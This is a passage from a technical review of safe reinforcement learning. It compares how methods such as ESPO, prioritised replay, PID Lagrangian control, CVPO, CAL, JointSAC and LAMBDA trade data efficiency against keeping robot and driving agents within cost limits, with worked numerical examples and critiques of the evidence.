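The totals have some value because ESPO's final policies were good. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO stayed within the limits and generally earned more reward than the baselines, although it only matched PCRPO on HumanoidStandup. ESPO could evidently use less data than the default without an obvious loss. A stronger test would record the step at which each method first reaches a given return and then stays within the limit.

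Fewer steps also don't bring an equal saving in time. On HumanoidStandup, ESPO used 36% fewer steps than PCRPO but finished only 26% sooner.

The saving is also weak evidence about harm during training, because ESPO aims to be safe at convergence rather than during learning. In the Safety-MuJoCo tasks, Gu and colleagues started optimising safety only after 40 updates, to encourage exploration. At the default batch size, that is 640,000 steps of learning from reward alone.

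### Separating the batch size from the update rule

ESPO differs from some baselines in both its batch size and its update rule. CRPO, for example, follows either the reward gradient or the cost gradient, but never both in one update. On HumanoidStandup, the two methods divided their 500 updates as follows:

| | Reward only | Reward and cost | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |
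| CRPO | 178 | – | 322 |

ESPO made far more updates aimed at improving the return than CRPO did, probably because of its three-mode update, which could have the same effect with a fixed batch size. The comparison therefore can't show what the changing batch size contributed.

PCRPO is a better baseline because it uses the same three modes with a fixed batch. ESPO earned more reward than PCRPO on Reacher and Walker and about the same on HumanoidStandup, and it used fewer steps on all three. This suggests that PCRPO's batches were larger than necessary, but not that the angle between the gradients is a good guide to batch size. On Walker and HumanoidStandup, u was 0, so ESPO could shrink its batches below the default size but not enlarge them. With a fixed batch of 10,200 steps, PCRPO would have used the same 5.1 million steps as ESPO on HumanoidStandup. Gu and colleagues do not report such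 a run, so a simpler explanation remains possible, that smaller batches work just as well for every update.

Two further experiments on Walker give indirect evidence:

- Raising u from 0 to 0.2 increased the return and lengthened training from 58 to 67 minutes. Extra data after a conflict may have helped, but the same amount of data spread over all updates might have helped too.
- Lowering the cost limit from 40 to 30 lengthened training from 58 to 63 minutes. Gu and colleagues attribute this to stronger conflict between reward and safety, which is how the rule should behave.

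Both results are in minutes, so they don't directly show how many more steps ESPO collected.

### Replaying the most surprising transitions

ESPO learns only from its latest batch. An off-policy method instead stores old transitions in a replay buffer and can learn from each of them many times. The simplest version picks transitions at random. If 10 out of 10,000 stored transitions are dangerous, a random batch of 256 contains at least one of them only about a quarter of the time.

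Prioritised experience replay picks transitions according to how wrong the agent's predictions were. The temporal-difference error of a transition is

δ = reward + γ × (predicted return from the next state) − (return predicted beforehand).

A large error means the agent still has something to learn from the transition. Prioritised replay picks transition i with probability

Pᵢ = |δᵢ|ᵏ / Σⱼ |δⱼ|ᵏ,

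where the exponent k is between 0 and 1. At k = 0 every transition is equally likely, and at k = 1 the probability is proportional to the error.

Oversampling some transitions biases the update, so each one gets a correcting weight

wᵢ = 1 / (N Pᵢ)^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. The exponent β usually rises to 1 during training, at which point the correction is complete.

The table continues the example, with an error of 5 for each of the 10 dangerous transitions and 0.05 for each of the others.

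| k | Average number of dangerous transitions in a batch of 256 | Weight of a dangerous transition at β = 1 | Weight of an ordinary transition at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 23.3 | 0.011 | 1.10 |

At β = 1, the dangerous transitions have the same total influence on average in every row. Prioritized replay makes learning steadier by spreading that influence over nearly every update, whereas uniform replay concentrates it in a few.

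These weights only restore the proportions in the buffer, so transitions from unusually hard training conditions still need their importance weights as well.

### Why ordinary priorities can miss danger

Many safe methods predict reward and cost separately, and a priority based only on the reward error can be low for a dangerous transition. Suppose the warehouse robot passes very close to a worker and delivers its parcel on time. If the agent predicted the reward correctly but badly underestimated the cost, the transition still has a low priority.

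Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, had this difficulty when training a simulated car. Their cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm it would cause. It was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes, and uniform replay rarely picked the spikes. They therefore use both errors in the priority:

p = (r|δ_r| + |δ_c|) / (1 + r),

where δ_r is the reward error, δ_c is the cost error, and r is the ratio of their sizes, limited to between 0.2 and 5. This gives more weight to whichever error is larger. For the near miss in the warehouse, with a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 2, the priority is about 1.7 instead of 0.1.

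But a reward error of 2 and a cost error of 0.1 also give 1.7, so the rule has no preference for safety, and the result depends on the units. Li and Okhrin's agent earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian, while the limit on its total cost is between 0.6 and 1. Reward errors could easily be larger than cost errors on these scales, and then transitions with surprising rewards would still dominate.

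Li and Okhrin also trained a version without prioritised replay to measure its effect. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded on real roads and was then tested on 75 new ones. One set of agents had a cost for the risk to all road users, and the other had a cost only for the risk to each agent's own car. The table shows the average risk to other road users in the test.

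| Cost used in training | Cost limit | Without prioritised replay | With prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to everyone | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.071 |
| Risk to everyone | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.088 |
| Risk to everyone | 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Risk to own car only | 0.6 | 0.154 | 0.099 |
| Risk to own car only | 0.75 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| Risk to own car only | 1.0 | 0.176 | 0.119 |

When the cost covered everyone, prioritised replay reduced this risk at all three limits, by 26% to 57%. The results are mixed for agents that considered only their own car. At a limit of 0.75, prioritised replay raised the risk both to others and to the car itself (0.044 compared with 0.038). Most averages in the table have a spread nearly as large as the average itself, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

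The training curves add some support. When the cost covered everyone and the limit was 1, both versions earned about the same reward, but only the version with prioritised replay converged to a policy within the limit.

This is reasonable evidence that prioritised replay can produce a safer policy from the same number of steps. Li and Okhrin do not report how many steps the other version would have needed to reach the same risk, so we can't tell how many steps the method saves. They also didn't test ordinary prioritised replay, so the improvement might not depend on including the cost error.

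### Using physical measures of danger

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, base the priority on the traffic situation instead of the prediction error. They calculate a risk score from

- the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their current speeds and paths,
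- the post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and
- whether a listed dangerous event is happening, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Shorter times give higher scores. The probability of replaying a transition is its score divided by the sum of all scores. A minimum score ensures that routine driving can still be replayed.

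A near miss gets a high priority under this rule even if the agent predicted everything correctly. The priority stays high after the agent has learned from the transition, whereas an error-based priority falls. This could help the agent remember how to handle rare dangers, but it spends computation on situations the agent has already mastered. The designer also has to know in advance which dangers the score should cover. For example, a score based on the time to collision would miss a robot that slowly tips over.

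Wang and colleagues report a reduction in collisions of up to 92.17%. This figure comes from an intersection where pedestrians cross illegally, where their system collided in 4% of tests and the three baselines collided in 93.5% to 97.5%. The figure is the baselines' average collision rate minus 4%, so it is in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 96%.

These results cannot be credited to replay alone, because the system also uses a second policy to correct risky actions and adds rewards for braking and avoiding obstacles. Wang and colleagues compare the whole system with standard algorithms and do not report a version with uniform replay.

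### Replaying successes instead

Replay can also prioritise transitions from good episodes. In *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, Lam and Chhabra (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a capture point on a piece of space debris without hitting the rest of it. They ranked recent episodes by success and total reward, and copied the transitions from the better half into a second buffer. A fixed share of each training batch came from this buffer while fewer than 40% of episodes succeeded. The share then fell steadily, reaching zero at a success rate of 80%.

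Replaying successes more often is meant to help early in training, when successes may be rarer than collisions. An agent that seldom replays a success learns slowly how to repeat it. The soft-risk schedule of Greenberg and colleagues, which keeps good episodes in the early updates, has a similar purpose. But favouring successes gives the agent fewer examples of collisions, so it could slow learning about danger in tasks where collisions are already rare.

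The arm learned to avoid the obstacle within about 200 to 300 episodes. It took about 1,200 to learn an earlier task, in which it followed a moving point with no obstacle and without prioritised replay. The difference can't be attributed to prioritised replay alone, because in the obstacle task the point stood still and the agent reused the value estimates it had learned in the earlier task. Lam and Chhabra suggest that prioritised replay contributed to the speed, but they did not run the obstacle task without it.

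### Replay cannot supply missing failures

All these replay rules choose among transitions already in the buffer, so data on a kind of failure that has not happened yet has to come from new episodes, such as episodes run under harder conditions.

Replaying one collision 25 times also teaches the agent less than 25 separate failures would. The agent can learn to avoid that collision, but it may learn irrelevant details, such as the colour of the worker's jacket, and it learns nothing about other ways to fail. Replay helps most when the buffer contains a variety of dangerous transitions that uniform sampling rarely picks. Near misses are useful here because they are more common than accidents.

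### Choosing which episodes a person labels

In some tasks no sensor can measure the cost, so a person has to watch recorded episodes and judge whether they were safe. *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reduces this work by asking for a judgement only when an episode is unlike earlier ones. If a robot runs 10,000 episodes and 500 of them are unlike earlier ones, the person labels only those 500.

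Labelling only new kinds of episodes reduces the number of labels needed, but not necessarily the number of episodes, because the robot has to run an episode before anyone can tell whether it is new. Better labels could still help the agent learn a safe policy sooner, but that would need a separate measurement. This approach could also miss rare harm if a dangerous episode closely resembles a safe one. For example, a robot that passes 5 centimetres from a worker may follow almost the same path as one that passes at 50 centimetres, so the person labelling episodes may never see the closer pass.

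## Constraint-handling optimisers and reuse of old data

Once the agent has a cost for each episode, from a sensor or from a person's labels, the update rule has to keep the policy's cost under the limit d. The common update rules learn from the same kind of batch and differ mainly in how steadily they hold the cost near the limit. Off-policy learning can save far more episodes because it uses each transition many times, but it relies on learned cost estimates that tend to be too low.

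### A price that adjusts itself

A Lagrangian method puts a price λ on each unit of cost, as the tabular algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang does. It works with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and C(π) its expected cost. For a fixed λ, any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise L over policies. The designer doesn't know the right price in advance, so the method looks for the λ at which this maximum is smallest. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), and a step downhill therefore gives

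λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d)),

where β is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

For each policy, the Lagrangian L is linear in the multiplier λ, so its maximum over policies is a convex function of λ, and any local minimum is also a global one. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this to show that the updates bring λ close to the value that minimises this function. The argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each λ before λ changes again, but in practice the agent usually makes only a few policy updates in between.

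Suppose the warehouse robot can increase its return by driving faster, and each extra unit of return adds one unit of cost. The correct value of λ is then 1, because the robot speeds up when λ is lower and slows down when it is higher. Let each policy update change the expected cost by 2(1 − λ), with d = 10 and β = 0.25. The robot has just reached the cost limit, and λ is still zero because the cost has not yet exceeded that limit. The last two columns of the table show a corrected version, explained below.

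| Update | Cost, Lagrangian | Price, Lagrangian | Cost, corrected | Price, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 1.25 | 12.0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 1.88 | 11.0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 2.06 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 1.72 | 9.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 1.02 | 9.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 0.30 | 9.8 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.14 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
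| 11 | 12.3 | 0.71 | 10.1 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 12.9 | 1.42 | 10.1 | 1.03 |

With the Lagrangian method, the cost peaks at update 3, but the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until update 5 because the cost is still above the limit. By then the multiplier is twice what it should be, so the robot slows down far more than necessary. The multiplier then collapses and the cycle starts again. In this simple model, the oscillations never die out.

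Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the same pattern in a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 200, where the Lagrange multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. A smaller β makes the overshoot worse. In the example, cutting β to a quarter of its value raises the peak cost from 13 to 15.7. Convergence proofs usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this can lead to many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

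### Damping the swings

The Lagrangian price is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID controller:

- a proportional term, which depends on how far the cost is above or below the limit now, and
- a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing.

The corrected columns add a proportional term of 0.25(C − d) to the running total. The Lagrange multiplier then changes as soon as the cost C crosses the limit d, and the swings fade. A derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit, although Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

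Over the twelve updates, the excess above the limit adds up to 13.9 without the correction and 5.3 with it. But the average cost falls only from 10.5 to 10.3, because the uncorrected robot also spends several updates well below the limit. In this example, the proportional term helps the robot satisfy the constraint more steadily but not learn faster, and if every unit of cost is equally harmful, it prevents little harm in total.

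The running total can also grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that it grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. If a robot exceeds its limit by 50 for 20 updates, the total reaches 1,000. If it then stays 5 below the limit, it would need 200 updates to bring the total back to zero, and it would be too cautious for most of them. The suggested remedy is to replace the total with a weighted average of recent violations, which in this example can't exceed 50. But the average shrinks to zero once the cost stays at the limit, so keeping a positive penalty requires the cost to stay slightly above the limit.

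Old data can help find the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, sooner. *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) updates the policy on new episodes only, but after several rounds it computes a multiplier from all stored transitions and switches to that value. In its experiments, the multiplier converged significantly faster than with the ordinary update. This gain in learning speed applies only to the multiplier.

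### Trust regions and switching

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO, 2017) uses each batch to estimate the current cost and how each policy parameter affects return and cost. It then looks for the step that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and changing the action probabilities by no more than a set amount. The limit on this change defines the trust region, within which the predictions should still be roughly correct. CPO does not carry a penalty weight for cost from one update to the next.

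For example, suppose the current cost is 9 and the limit is 10. One unit of the first parameter adds 1 to the return and 2 to the cost, and one unit of the second lowers the cost by 1 without affecting the return. The step can be at most 1 unit long. Changing only the first parameter by 1 would increase the return by 1 but raise the cost to 11. The best permitted step is (0.8, 0.6), which increases the return by 0.8 and brings the cost to exactly 10. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, CPO first takes a step that lowers the cost.

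CPO predicts how an update will change the cost using a linear approximation, starting from a noisy estimate of the current cost. Each update also needs a time-consuming search for a step size that works. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in the original Safety Gym comparison.

CRPO, one of the baselines for ESPO, lowers the cost in any update where the batch's estimated cost is above the limit plus a small tolerance, and raises the return in all others. It has no Lagrange multiplier to tune, or to cause overshoot by accumulating past violations. However, each decision depends on one noisy estimate. If the true cost is 11, the limit is 10 and the estimate has a standard error of 2, about 31% of batches will appear to be within the limit, leaving aside the tolerance. In those updates CRPO ignores safety, whereas a Lagrangian method would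 only slightly reduce the weight it gives to cost.

### Using each transition thousands of times

These rules normally work on-policy, which means that they learn only from the latest batch. To learn from a replay buffer instead, an off-policy method needs a cost estimate Q_c(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. It trains this estimate towards

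c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where c and s′ come from a stored transition and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. The transition only records what happened after action a in state s. This doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so the transition remains useful after the policy has changed. The agent learns an estimate Q_r of future return in the same way.

An on-policy method that makes ten passes over each batch uses every transition ten times. An off-policy method that makes 20 updates after every step, each with 256 stored transitions, uses every transition 5,120 times on average. The extra updates require more computation but cause no additional collisions.

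### Constrained variational policy optimisation

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for stored data, CVPO, that solves for the price afresh in every update:

1. Draw a batch of stored transitions and update Q_r and Q_c.
2. In each state of the batch, sample several actions from the current policy and look up their estimated returns and costs.
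3. Solve for two numbers, the price λ and a temperature η, so that the new action probabilities meet the cost limit and stay close to the old ones.
4. Give each action a new probability proportional to π(a|s) · exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η).
5. Train the policy network to imitate these probabilities, again with a limit on how much it may change.

Step 3 is a convex problem that usually has a single solution, and step 5 is ordinary supervised learning. The next table shows step 4 for three speeds that are equally likely at first, with η = 2.

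| | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 10 | 8 | 4 | |
| Estimated cost | 6 | 2 | 1 | |
| Old probability | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| New probability, λ = 1 | 23% | 63% | 14% | 2.8 |
| New probability, λ = 1.5 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.2 |

With a limit of 2.2, the solver would set the Lagrange multiplier to about 1.5 without waiting for violations to accumulate. This removes the main cause of overshoot in the Lagrangian method.

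CVPO also has a worst-case bound on the cost of the next policy, similar to CPO's, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a typical trust region of 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,500δ, where δ is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old.

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO with ten random seeds on each of five tasks, in which a simulated robot circles inside a safe zone or reaches targets while avoiding obstacles. They shortened the episodes and fixed the layout of the goal tasks to speed up training. CVPO earned about as much reward as an unconstrained on-policy method and met the cost limit better than most baselines. CPO exceeded the limit on the goal and button tasks, probably because of errors in its predictions.

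Liu and colleagues claim in their introduction that CVPO is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy methods, but they define sample efficiency as using few violations as well as few interactions. The ratio of 100 to 1,000 that they report refers to the violations accumulated before reaching a given reward. The learning curves show that CVPO also needs far fewer transitions, but the paper gives no separate ratio for these. The reduction in violations combines faster learning with safer behaviour during training, so the reduction in episodes could be much smaller.

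Even with PID control, the off-policy Lagrangian baselines met the cost limit less well than the on-policy ones. The off-policy baselines reused their data just as CVPO did, which suggests that their difficulty came from how they used the cost estimates.

### Why unsafe policies look safe

An agent that selects actions with low estimated cost also tends to select actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates is 6.9 on average. With a limit of 8, the agent would wrongly treat the action with that estimate as safe. The error then spreads, because the estimate for one state becomes part of the training target for the states before it.

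*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this does more damage to cost estimates than to return estimates. Underestimating every return by 3 doesn't change which action looks best, but underestimating every cost by 3 makes a policy with a true cost of 10 appear to meet a limit of 8, so the method lowers the penalty on cost when it should raise it. Wu and colleagues compared the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy Lagrangian method, with the average cost of 100 test episodes. They found severe underestimation, and SAC-Lag also satisfied its constraints poorly.

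Setting the penalty weight from costs measured in recent episodes would avoid part of the problem. The weight would then rise when the policy is unsafe, but the agent would still rely on Q_c to decide which actions to change.

### Allowing for errors in the cost estimate

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, trains four to six cost networks that start from different random weights. Its cost estimate is their average prediction plus k times their standard deviation, with k = 0.5 in nearly all tasks. If four networks predict costs of 6, 7, 9 and 10, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the cautious estimate is about 8.8. With a limit of 8.5, the policy would be judged safe using the average but unsafe using the cautious estimate. ORAC instead subtracts the disagreement between networks, to encourage exploration of uncertain actions.

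As data accumulate, the networks' estimates get closer together and CAL becomes less conservative. But the networks all learn from the same stored transitions, so their estimates can be close and still be wrong. On PointButton2, where costs are sparse, even the conservative cost estimate was not too high early in training.

CAL also replaces the price λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + c(C − d)),

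where C is the cautious estimate and c a constant set by the designer. With λ = 2, c = 10 and a limit of 5, an estimate of 5.1 gives a price of 3 and an estimate of 4.9 gives a price of 1. This has much the same damping effect as the proportional term in PID control.

CAL makes 20 updates per environment step in most tasks. Wu and colleagues tested it on modified Safety Gym tasks and on simulated walking robots whose speed limit was half an unconstrained agent's speed. They averaged each result over six seeds. The on-policy baselines trained for 5 million steps. CAL matched the best baseline's reward in each task with far fewer steps, although one baseline earned more in several Safety Gym tasks. Wu and colleagues plot these differences but give no ratio. None of the on-policy baselines met the constraint on every task.

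A further experiment separates the two kinds of gain. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues gave the off-policy baselines 10 or 20 updates per step as well. The baselines' rewards improved but their constraint satisfaction didn't. Reusing data more often therefore made them learn faster without making them safer. CAL's own ablations point the same way:

- With k = 0, CAL violated its constraints much more often and never learned a safe policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1.
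- With c = 0, its cost and reward oscillated severely.
- Larger values of c reduced the oscillations but slowed the improvement in reward.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where it bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, each with a required return on spending. The platform collected 51.2 million records a week and updated the policy only weekly, so every method had to learn from large, fixed batches. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method (226 against 96 on a normalised scale) and had a lower violation rate (17.3% against 19.5%). This is good evidence that CAL makes better use of the same data, but a 17% violation rate would be far too high for a robot working near people.

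### Comparisons at equal numbers of steps

Safety Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained several methods for 10 million steps on three Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. They used nearly the same settings for every task and describe no separate tuning. TRPO-Lag is an on-policy Lagrangian method, and WCSAC is an off-policy method that limits the CVaR of the cost. Each cell gives the final policy's return and then its cost.

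| Task | TRPO-Lag | CPO | SAC-Lag | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 19.8 / 75 | 35.5 / 13 | 57.5 / 182 | 1.3 / 93 |
| PointGoal1 | −1.6 / 27 | −0.4 / 43 | 25.7 / 57 | −5.1 / 42 |
| HopperVelocity | 868 / 15 | 531 / 19 | 1,218 / 265 | 458 / 75 |

SAC-Lag earned the highest return of these four on every task, but it also exceeded the limit on every task, by a factor of 2 to 11. High returns are easier to earn when a policy ignores the limit, so a chart of returns alone would misleadingly show SAC-Lag as the fastest learner. No method met the limit on PointGoal1.

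These results provide little evidence about heavy reuse of data. The published settings list five updates per training round, and each round is one episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each update uses 256 transitions, SAC-Lag used each transition little more than once, compared with thousands of times in CAL.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) compares its algorithm, JointSAC, with other methods. JointSAC learns to estimate the agent's smallest future distance from failure, which is negative if the agent will fail, and multiplies it by a constant K. It then values an action at roughly the smaller of its expected return and this scaled safety estimate, rather than subtracting a weighted safety penalty from the return. With K = 800, an action with an expected return of 300 and a safety distance of 0.5 is worth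 300, because the scaled safety estimate is 400. If the distance is −0.1, the action is worth −80, however high its expected return.

Rao and colleagues trained every method for about 5 million steps with a cost limit of zero, while an adversary pushed the robot. They used five seeds, with 300 test episodes for each. The baselines came from OmniSafe, which provides standard implementations of safe learning algorithms. PPO-Lag is an on-policy Lagrangian method, and PCPO is a trust-region method that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. The table shows return and cost.

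| Task | JointSAC | PCPO | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 941 / 0.00 | −2,916 / 0.38 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,238 / 0.00 | 422 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,039 / 0.01 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0.00 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 2,057 / 0.02 | 829 / 0.11 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC combined high returns with almost no violations, and its results varied much less between seeds on most tasks. On an earlier version of HalfCheetahVelocity, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 153 with a standard deviation of 341. These figures are consistent with four nearly safe runs and one with a cost of about 760, so an evaluation with only five seeds can easily miss a serious failure.

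The comparison favours JointSAC in three ways. First, the cost limit is zero and the cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier in the basic Lagrangian method can rise but never fall. Second, JointSAC learns from a continuous distance to failure, while the baselines learn only from a cost of 1 per violation. Third, Rao and colleagues tuned K for each task but do not describe any tuning of the baselines. This tuning matters because an agent with too low a K gives up reward to stay unnecessarily far from danger, and a high K made training unstable in one task. Trying ten values of K with one run each would take 50 million steps.

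The table shows safer final policies after equal training, not how many steps each method needs to reach a given return. Rao and colleagues also don't claim safety during learning, which they say would require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore.

### Measuring how long violations last

Two robots that each spend 40 steps in a forbidden zone have the same cost, even if one touches its edge 40 times and the other drives straight into the middle and stays there. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that separates them, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

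1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the worst 10% of batches, separately for each third of training.

On PointCircle1, this measure changes the ranking of the same methods.

| Method | Cost per step during training | EMCC, last third of training |
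|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.21 |

SAC-Lag had the highest cost rate and the lowest EMCC. It violated the constraint often but briefly, while WCSAC's longest violations lasted for most of an episode. SAC-Lag is therefore safer when harm builds up during a long violation, such as a motor overheating after a minute above its speed limit, while WCSAC is safer when any step in violation could cause harm, such as a robot hitting a worker.

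Comparisons between on-policy and off-policy methods are less reliable because step 2 takes the maximum over a batch, and the batch sizes differ. In this task, TRPO-Lag and CPO collected 20 episodes per batch, while the off-policy methods collected one. Suppose that violations last for 80% of one episode in 20 and 20% of each of the others. With single-episode batches, the worst 10% average 0.5. With batches of 20, about 64% of batches contain at least one 80% episode, so the worst 10% average 0.8 for the same behaviour. This problem doesn't affect the reversal between SAC-Lag and WCSAC, because both use single-episode batches.

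A low EMCC can also come from an unsafe policy. Eckel and colleagues designed a small test, Circle2D, in which the agent should approach the centre of a forbidden circle without entering the circle. On the three levels where the agent can enter it, TRPO-Lag learned to go straight to the centre. Late in training, it had the lowest EMCC of the five methods because the direct route kept its violations short, but its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5.

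## Learned models, demonstrations and earlier tasks

Most of the methods described so far learn from episodes of the task itself. An agent can also train on episodes simulated by a learned model, copy demonstrations, start from experience of related tasks, or learn a measure of danger that makes its own episodes more informative. All four can reduce the number of real episodes needed, but they use other resources that an episode count often leaves out.

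### Counting the data used beforehand

Suppose a robot needs 20,000 episodes to learn a safe policy from scratch in a new warehouse. A pretrained robot needs only 4,000, but its pretraining used 30,000 recorded episodes from other warehouses.

| New warehouses | Total episodes, from scratch | Total episodes, pretrained (with recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 34,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 38,000 |
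| 10 | 200,000 | 70,000 |

In the first warehouse, pretraining reduces the number of new episodes by 80% but raises the total, including pretraining episodes, by 70%. It reduces the cumulative total only from the second warehouse on.

Harm should be counted separately from episodes. Suppose that the robots in the recordings and the pretrained robot collide once in 1,000 episodes, while a robot that learns from scratch collides once in 200. For one warehouse, the pretrained robot's 34,000 episodes (30,000 recorded and 4,000 of its own) then include 34 collisions, while the 20,000 episodes of learning from scratch include 100. If the 30,000 episodes came from a simulator, they caused no real collisions, but the robot might then need more than 4,000 real episodes to correct the simulator's errors.

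### Training on imagined episodes

A world model is a simulator that the agent learns from its own data. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use one in a method called LAMBDA, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Train the model to predict the next state, the reward and the cost.
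3. Generate imagined sequences with the model, and use them to improve the policy.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The agent can collide thousands of times in episodes simulated with a learned model without hurting anyone. But a policy trained this way tends to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can drive through a shelf, the policy may learn to drive into it.

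To limit this, LAMBDA draws several versions of the model that are plausible given the data and tries the policy in each. It uses the highest estimated return and the highest estimated cost, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. For example, if five versions predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 27 and the limit is 25, the average of 18.8 is under the limit, but LAMBDA uses 27 and keeps lowering the cost.

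Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks in which the robot sees only small camera images. They report that it met the cost limit in all six and was more sample-efficient than the model-free methods they compared it with, which learn without a model of the environment.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, aim for a cost close to zero. Their world model compresses each observation into a short internal state and makes its predictions there. One version of the method trains a policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, each starting from a stored observation. Another plans before every action:

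1. Sample many action sequences and predict the return and cost of each.
2. If too few sequences meet the cost limit, rank all of them by cost. Otherwise, rank those that meet it by return.
3. Sample new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeat several times.
4. Carry out only the first action, then plan again.

The planner judges a sequence by scaling its predicted cost up to a full episode. A cost of 0.03 over 15 steps becomes 2 over 1,000 steps, which would exceed a limit of 1.

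SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using either camera images or simpler sensors. In the same experiments, safe model-free algorithms needed substantially more interaction to converge. SafeDreamer requires more computation, however, and planning before every action can be too slow for real-time use, so one version uses a trained policy instead.

Neither method guarantees safety during learning, because the first real episodes come before the model has learned anything about the hazards.

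### How small errors build up

If a model has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, the chance of at least one such error is 14% over 15 steps and 63% over 100. Short imagined sequences limit this problem, but the agent then needs a separate estimate of what happens after the last imagined step. That estimate can also be wrong, and errors in learned cost estimates tend to make policies look safer than they are.

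Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use a bound that shows how quickly the errors can grow. If two environments differ by at most ε in their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities, the expected return of a policy differs between them by at most

ε · [1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)²].

The bound also applies when one of the environments is a learned model. The table uses ε = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1.

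| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Largest error in the predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.9 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and the possible error about 100 times as large. The same bound holds for costs, so a model that is accurate to one part in 1,000 at every step might still be too inaccurate to check a cost limit of 5. The actual error is often much smaller, because some of the per-step errors cancel out.

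### Why a model learns rare hazards last

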